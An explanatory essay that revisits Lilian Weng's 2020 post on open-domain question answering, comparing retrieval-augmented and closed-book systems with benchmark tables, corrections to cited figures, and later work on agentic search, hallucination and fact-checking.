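The entry for RAG is 56.1, but the figure in the conference version of its paper is 56.8. The entry for ORQA, 31.3, appears to be its score on the development set, not the test set.

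The table shows that generators had overtaken readers by the autumn of 2020, but it compares whole systems that differ in several ways. The number of passages probably explains much of Fusion-in-Decoder's lead over RAG. Without the 3.5 points it gained from the extra 90 passages, the base version of Fusion-in-Decoder would be roughly level with RAG on Natural Questions, though still ahead on TriviaQA. Model size does not explain the lead, since the base version has 220 million weights, about half as many as BART-large, and uses the same DPR retriever as RAG on Natural Questions. The retriever also matters, as replacing DPR with BM25 lowered the large version's score from 51.4% to 44.1%.

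### From joint training to prompts

The post came out five months after the RAG paper and three months after Fusion-in-Decoder and the tutorial by Chen and Yih, before retrieval-augmented generation was widely used. Weng calls the general design "retriever-generator" and mentions "generative question answering" as another name for it.

In 2020, Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the generator together, which requires access to the weights of both. Later, it became common to add retrieved passages to the prompt of a general-purpose model without changing its weights, so builders could use a model available only through a company's API.

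Weng's post describes a forerunner of this approach, a 2020 study in which Fabio Petroni and colleagues gave BERT passages from an ordinary search engine without training it on question answering. BERT matched a supervised baseline. It also handled irrelevant passages, but only if the question and the passage were entered as two marked segments.

By 2023 the prompt had become the usual place for retrieved text. In *Prompt Engineering*, posted on 15 March, Weng (2023) recommends retrieval when a task needs private information or facts newer than the model's training data. Her main example is a 2022 study by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues, who took 20 web pages from Google Search, cut them into six-sentence paragraphs and ranked the paragraphs by TF-IDF. The prompt contained the evidence, then the question, then a space for the answer. Putting the question before the evidence gave worse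 results on every dataset. Weng calls this format "closed-book" question answering, although by her 2020 definition a system that receives evidence is open-book.

The study compares three ways of scoring answers. The RAG-Sequence sum, with TF-IDF similarity as the passage weight and no training, did worst. The best method also used the probability of the question given the passage and the proposed answer.

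The language model's training data ended in 2020, and Google Search did not fully make up for this. Even with search, the model did much worse on questions about later years than on questions about earlier ones. Weng suspects that the retrieved text conflicted with what the model had learned.

The same post describes models that search more than once. In Self-Ask, a model writes follow-up questions, which a search engine can answer before the model continues. Toolformer learns when to call a search engine or a calculator. Its makers inserted possible calls into ordinary text and kept those whose results made the next words easier to predict. REALM's training had used much the same test to judge passages. *Augmented Language Models* (2023), a survey that Weng recommends, defines a tool as an external module whose output goes into the model's context, so a retriever counts as one.

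### Models that run their own searches

Systems from 2020 search once, using the user's question as the query. Many current systems let the model write its own queries, read the results and search again. This makes it harder to tell whether a good answer is due to the retriever or the model.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, separated the two by fixing the document collection. They started from BrowseComp, a set of questions that OpenAI researchers made deliberately hard to answer by browsing the web. People checked that a collection of about 100,000 documents held enough evidence to answer 830 of them. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. A language model judged the answers, so correct ones did not have to match a reference word for word.

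| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Correct with all evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 | 93.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 | – |

Replacing BM25 with the embedding model added 21 points for GPT-4.1 and 14 for GPT-5. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 added 41 points with BM25 and 35 with the embedding model. The last column suggests that most of the difficulty lies in finding the evidence. Qwen3-32B could usually answer once it had the right documents, but it searched less than once per question.

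Repeated searching also finds documents that a single search misses. When the query was the full question, the embedding model's top 100 results included 48% of the evidence documents. GPT-5's 22 searches returned about 109 results per question, some probably repeats, and those results included 79% of the evidence. Writing new queries helped far more than reading further down one list would have.

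The model therefore now does part of the work that a retriever did in 2020. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the retriever altogether and let models search the raw files with standard command-line programs such as grep, which finds lines containing a given pattern. On the same 830 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0% correctly with the embedding model and 80.0% with these programs, at 29% lower cost.

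The file-searching system's advantage seems to come mainly from checking exact phrases and reading the text around them, rather than from finding more documents. It correctly answered 176 questions that the other system missed, and for 142 of those the embedding model had already returned at least one document containing the answer. But the two systems differed in more than their search method, because the file-searching system ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, which has its own prompts and ways of managing long tasks. Access to full documents may also explain some of the gain. In tests by Chen and colleagues, adding a tool for opening whole documents raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6% with the same retriever.

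File search also scales poorly. On a sample of 100 questions, Li and colleagues found that doubling the collection to 200,000 documents cut accuracy by 13.6 points and more than doubled the cost. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%. DPR's Wikipedia index holds 21 million passages, and a collection of that size still seems to need an index built in advance.

The retriever has thus lasted better than the rest of the 2020 pipeline, and the model can now call it as a tool many times. Neither of these newer systems uses the span-marking reader, which let users look up every answer in the source text. Citations are a less reliable way to check an answer. With the embedding model, 83% of GPT-5's citations pointed to documents that people had marked as evidence, compared with 59% of GPT-4.1's.

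These systems also lack joint training of the retriever and the model, which Chen and colleagues list as a direction for future research. Some developers do train a model to search better by rewarding correct answers, much as R^3 learned to choose passages.

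## Answering without documents, and the problem of invented answers

In closed-book question answering, a model must answer from its weights alone. Weng describes two such experiments from 2020, one with Google's T5 and one with OpenAI's GPT-3.

### T5 without documents

In pretraining, T5 fills gaps in text from the web. For example, it has to supply "D. Roosevelt was" and "in" when they are removed from "President Franklin D. Roosevelt was born in January 1882". In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) tested how many facts the model could later produce when asked. They fine-tuned it on question-answer pairs without the documents that come with the datasets. They also gave the largest model 100,000 extra pretraining steps on Wikipedia sentences with a name or date hidden, a method that had worked for REALM. The table gives exact match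 in per cent.

| System | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA, open | TriviaQA, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 220 million weights | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 | 29.1 |
| T5, 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 28.7 | 35.9 |
| T5, 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 | 43.4 |
| T5, 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| T5, 11 billion, extra pretraining | 34.8 | 40.8 | 51.0 | 60.5 |
| DPR | 41.5 | 42.4 | 57.9 | – |

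Larger models did better on every dataset, but the gains varied widely. Increasing model size from 220 million to 11 billion weights added 18.5 points on TriviaQA's open test set but only 6.7 on Natural Questions.

Weng writes that T5 with 11 billion parameters can match DPR, but DPR leads on all three datasets in this table. Earlier scores for the same model fit her claim a little better. They were 36.6% on Natural Questions, the figure in the comparison table she reprints, and 44.7% on WebQuestions, which is higher than DPR's score.

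She also describes DPR as three BERT-base models with 330 million weights each, but that number is almost certainly the total. BERT-base has 110 million weights, according to *End-to-End Open-Domain Question Answering with BERTserini* (2019). Karpukhin and colleagues used two copies as encoders, and Ma and colleagues describe a third as the reader. Guu and colleagues list 330 million for the whole of REALM. T5 is therefore about 33 times as large as DPR's networks together, not 11 times. T5 still needs less storage, about 44 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, while DPR's passage embeddings alone take up 65.

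Exact match probably undercounts T5's correct answers, because the model words them freely. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers to Natural Questions that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. Twenty were correct but worded differently, such as an actress's full legal name instead of the name she uses. Another 20 were correct but missing from the reference answers, and 17 were responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or article they referred to. The other 93 were wrong. Correcting for these cases raised T5's score to 57.8%, but this can't be compared with DPR's 41.5% because Roberts and colleagues did not check DPR's answers this way.

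"How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?" (Roberts et al., 2020) lists two drawbacks of the closed-book design besides the lack of sources and the difficulty of changing a fact. Training doesn't guarantee that the model learns a particular fact, and the model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers" when it is unsure.

### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI tested it on questions without any fine-tuning. In the "zero-shot" setting, the prompt contained only an instruction before each question. In the "one-shot" setting it included one solved example, and in the "few-shot" setting it included as many as fit within the model's limit of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100.

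| Examples in the prompt | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 14.4% | 64.3% |
| One | 23.0% | 25.3% | 68.0% |
| Many | 29.9% | 41.5% | 71.2% |

Examples doubled the score on Natural Questions and nearly tripled it on WebQuestions, but added only seven points on TriviaQA. A few dozen examples on other subjects can't have taught GPT-3 many of the facts it needed, so most of the gain probably came from showing it what kind of answer to give for each dataset. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unfamiliar to GPT-3. They also thought that Natural Questions requires more detailed knowledge of Wikipedia than the model had learned.

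Weng reports that GPT-3, when given examples, can match or exceed the best fine-tuned baseline on TriviaQA. That baseline was RAG. Fusion-in-Decoder scores higher than both in her comparison table.

The summary table in lil-log's copy of the post lists GPT-3's pretraining as "NSP on CommonCrawl data", but GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token. NSP, or next sentence prediction, is a BERT task in which the model judges whether one of two sentences follows the other (*Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering*, 2021). Common Crawl, a very large collection of web pages, made up only 60% of GPT-3's training mix, and the rest came from other web pages, books and Wikipedia. The table also lists Common Crawl as the source for T5's extra pretraining on names and dates, though the main text correctly gives Wikipedia.

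### Questions the models had already seen

A model fine-tuned on thousands of question-answer pairs may remember them. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured how much this helps on the standard tests. They found repeated answers with a program but needed people to identify repeated questions. For each of 1,000 test questions per dataset, annotators checked up to 50 training questions with similar answers. About 30% of the test questions had a paraphrase among these, usually differing by only a word or two. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" appears in the training data with "does" instead of "plays".

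The researchers then sorted the test questions into groups that match the three levels of difficulty Weng borrows from them. The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions as percentages. The nearest-neighbour programs find the most similar training question and return its answer.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, repeated answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
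| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5, 11 billion weights | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour, embeddings | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Nearest neighbour, TF-IDF | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

T5 scored highest on repeated questions but answered fewer than one in ten correctly when both the question and the answer were new. Closed-book BART did no better overall than looking up the most similar training question. Lewis and colleagues compared scores on different parts of the test sets. Weng writes that models did worse when duplicates were removed from the training set, but the researchers removed nothing and retrained none of the published models.

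Memory explains only part of the drop. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and public figures, tend to recur in the training data, so the questions in the last column are about rarer things. The gap between T5 and the open-book systems also disappears on WebQuestions, where T5 correctly answered 22.0% of the new questions with new answers, against 21.1% for RAG and 22.2% for DPR. T5 may have benefited from also training on the development questions, which gave it about 10% more data than the other systems.

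GPT-3 avoids this problem because OpenAI did not fine-tune it on the datasets. Its pretraining text may still have contained test questions. OpenAI tried to remove them, but a bug in the filter left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

### The prompt with question marks

In November 2020, Weng added an example to the post that uses a sample prompt from OpenAI containing eleven questions and their answers. Six ask about real things, such as Batman and the capital of California, and have short, correct answers. The other five ask about invented names, such as "torsalplexity" and "Kozar-09", and have the answer "?". Weng added two questions and let GPT-3 complete the answers. It replied that H1N1 is a strain of influenza, but answered "?" when asked what COVID-19 is.

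Weng offers this as an example of a model not making up answers it doesn't know. GPT-3's reply of "?" to the question about COVID-19 supports her point, even though it looks like a failure. It was probably the right reply, because the Common Crawl pages in the model's training data date from 2016 to 2019, before the disease had a name.

GPT-3 produced only two of the thirteen answers. The other eleven, including the replies to the invented names, were already in the prompt. Two answers are too few to estimate how often the model would admit ignorance, or to explain why it did so here. GPT-3 may have answered "?" to the COVID-19 question because the name resembles "Kozar-09", which the prompt had marked with "?". It did answer the question on H1N1, another mix of letters and digits, which is weak evidence against this explanation. A proper test would need hundreds of questions, including many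 about real but obscure things, and would count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

Exact match gives zero to both "?" and a wrong answer, so it does not distinguish abstaining from being wrong. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this kind of scoring rewards guessing. Suppose a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, guessing averages 0.1 points and abstaining scores 0. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points and abstaining still scores 0. With that penalty, guessing has a higher average score than abstaining only when the guess is more likely right than wrong.

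Under the same penalty, if every miss on Natural Questions counted as an error, DPR would score 41.5 − 58.5 = −17 points per hundred questions, and T5, with 34.8% correct, would score about −30. A program that replied "?" to every question would score 0. Of the systems in the 2020 comparison table, only the large version of Fusion-in-Decoder would score higher, at about 3 points.

### Hallucination in the 2024 survey

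In July 2024 Weng published a whole survey on invented answers, but its 24 references do not include the 2020 post.

The survey distinguishes in-context hallucination, such as a RAG system misreporting its passages, from extrinsic hallucination, such as a closed-book system inventing a date. In-context hallucinations are inconsistent with the text supplied to the model, while extrinsic ones are unsupported by the pretraining data. Searching all the pretraining data for every answer would be impractical, so Weng treats the data as a stand-in for world knowledge and asks whether external sources can verify the output. This stand-in is imperfect because, as she notes, web text includes outdated and incorrect information that a model may memorise. She requires a model to be factual and to say when it does not know something.

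Some tests in the survey give credit for admitting ignorance. TruthfulQA has 817 questions based on common misconceptions, and it counts a refusal as truthful. The best model in the original study scored 58%, compared with 94% for people. SelfAware mixes 2,337 answerable questions with 1,032 that have no agreed answer, for example because they ask about an imagined future. Larger models were better at telling the two groups apart.

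A model's own probabilities can also help it decide when to abstain. Weng cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which the probabilities models assigned to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right. Fine-tuning on human feedback made the match worse.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that fine-tuning a closed-book model to add missing facts can damage its existing knowledge. Weng uses their experiment as her main evidence on how fine-tuning causes hallucination.

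The researchers first tested which questions their model, Google's PaLM 2-M, could already answer. They put each question to it with ten different sets of four examples. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, which makes 170 attempts per question. They called a fact Unknown if every attempt failed, which happened for 36% of the questions. They sorted the rest, the Known facts, into three grades. A fact was HighlyKnown if the most probable answer was right with every set of examples, MaybeKnown if it was right with only some of them, and WeaklyKnown if it was never right but at least one sampled answer was.

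The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested them on separate questions. The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones. If they stopped training when accuracy on the development set peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the Unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen.

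The most extreme case was a model trained only on Unknown facts. Its test accuracy was 37.5% with early stopping and 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions the original model had answered reliably, its accuracy dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%. A model trained only on MaybeKnown facts barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.2%. It also did better than one trained only on HighlyKnown facts, apparently because it was trained on facts the original model answered less reliably.

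Gekhman and colleagues summarise the effect in an equation fitted to all their training runs:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known facts learned ÷ all training facts) − 8.3 × (Unknown facts learned ÷ all training facts)

If a training set is half Known and half Unknown, a model that has learned all the Known facts and none of the Unknown ones should score 36.9 + 3.65 = 40.6%. Once it has learned the Unknown ones as well, it should score 36.4%, slightly less than the 36.9% expected if it had learned nothing. The effect was weaker but still present for types of fact that did not occur in the training set.

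One common explanation is that such training rewards a model for stating things it has no basis for, and that the model then does the same on other questions. The experiment fits this explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers tested only one model and measured hallucination indirectly, as a loss of accuracy on short answers. Roberts and colleagues had fine-tuned T5 for 20,000 steps and seen no sign of overfitting, although they did not separate facts the model knew from facts it did not. Their validation scores usually levelled off after a few hundred steps, which fits Gekhman and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has.

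### Retrieval as a check and a correction

Retrieval can give a model new facts without changing its weights. Weng's 2024 survey also describes ways to use retrieval after a model has written its answer. FActScore (2023) splits a text, such as a biography, into single claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. A language model judged the claims more accurately with retrieved passages than without them. The biographies contained more errors about obscure people, and more towards the end of the text.

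SAFE, from 2024, uses a language model to check each claim through a series of Google searches. It agreed with human annotators on 72% of claims, and was right in 76% of the cases where they disagreed. It cost about a twentieth as much as the annotators. The accompanying score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, counted up to a target, so that a model cannot score well by writing one safe sentence. A model that replies "I don't know" also scores zero, so the measure tests only the first of Weng's two requirements.

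Other methods use the evidence to correct the answer. RARR writes search queries about each sentence of a draft, keeps the most relevant document for each query, and prompts a language model to check whether the document disagrees with the draft. It uses a second prompt to revise the text only if there is a disagreement, changing as little as possible. It then returns the revised text with a list of the evidence. FAVA also corrects drafts, using an editor trained on Wikipedia paragraphs with deliberately inserted errors. Another method has the model produce several lines of reasoning, searches for support for each with BM25, and keeps the answer that the retrieved text supports best.

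The survey also covers RECITE, a closed-book substitute for retrieval in which the model writes out a relevant passage from memory and then answers from it. This worked about as well as retrieving passages with BM25, but both did worse than supplying the correct passage. For about 12% of questions, the answer was right even though the recited passage was wrong, so a recitation is poor evidence of where an answer came from.

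GopherCite (2022) retrieves web pages and answers with quotations from them. A separate model, trained on human preferences, scores each answer, and the system replies "I don't know" if the score falls below a threshold. Unlike with the "?" prompt for GPT-3, developers can set this threshold themselves and measure how many fewer questions the system answers when they raise it.
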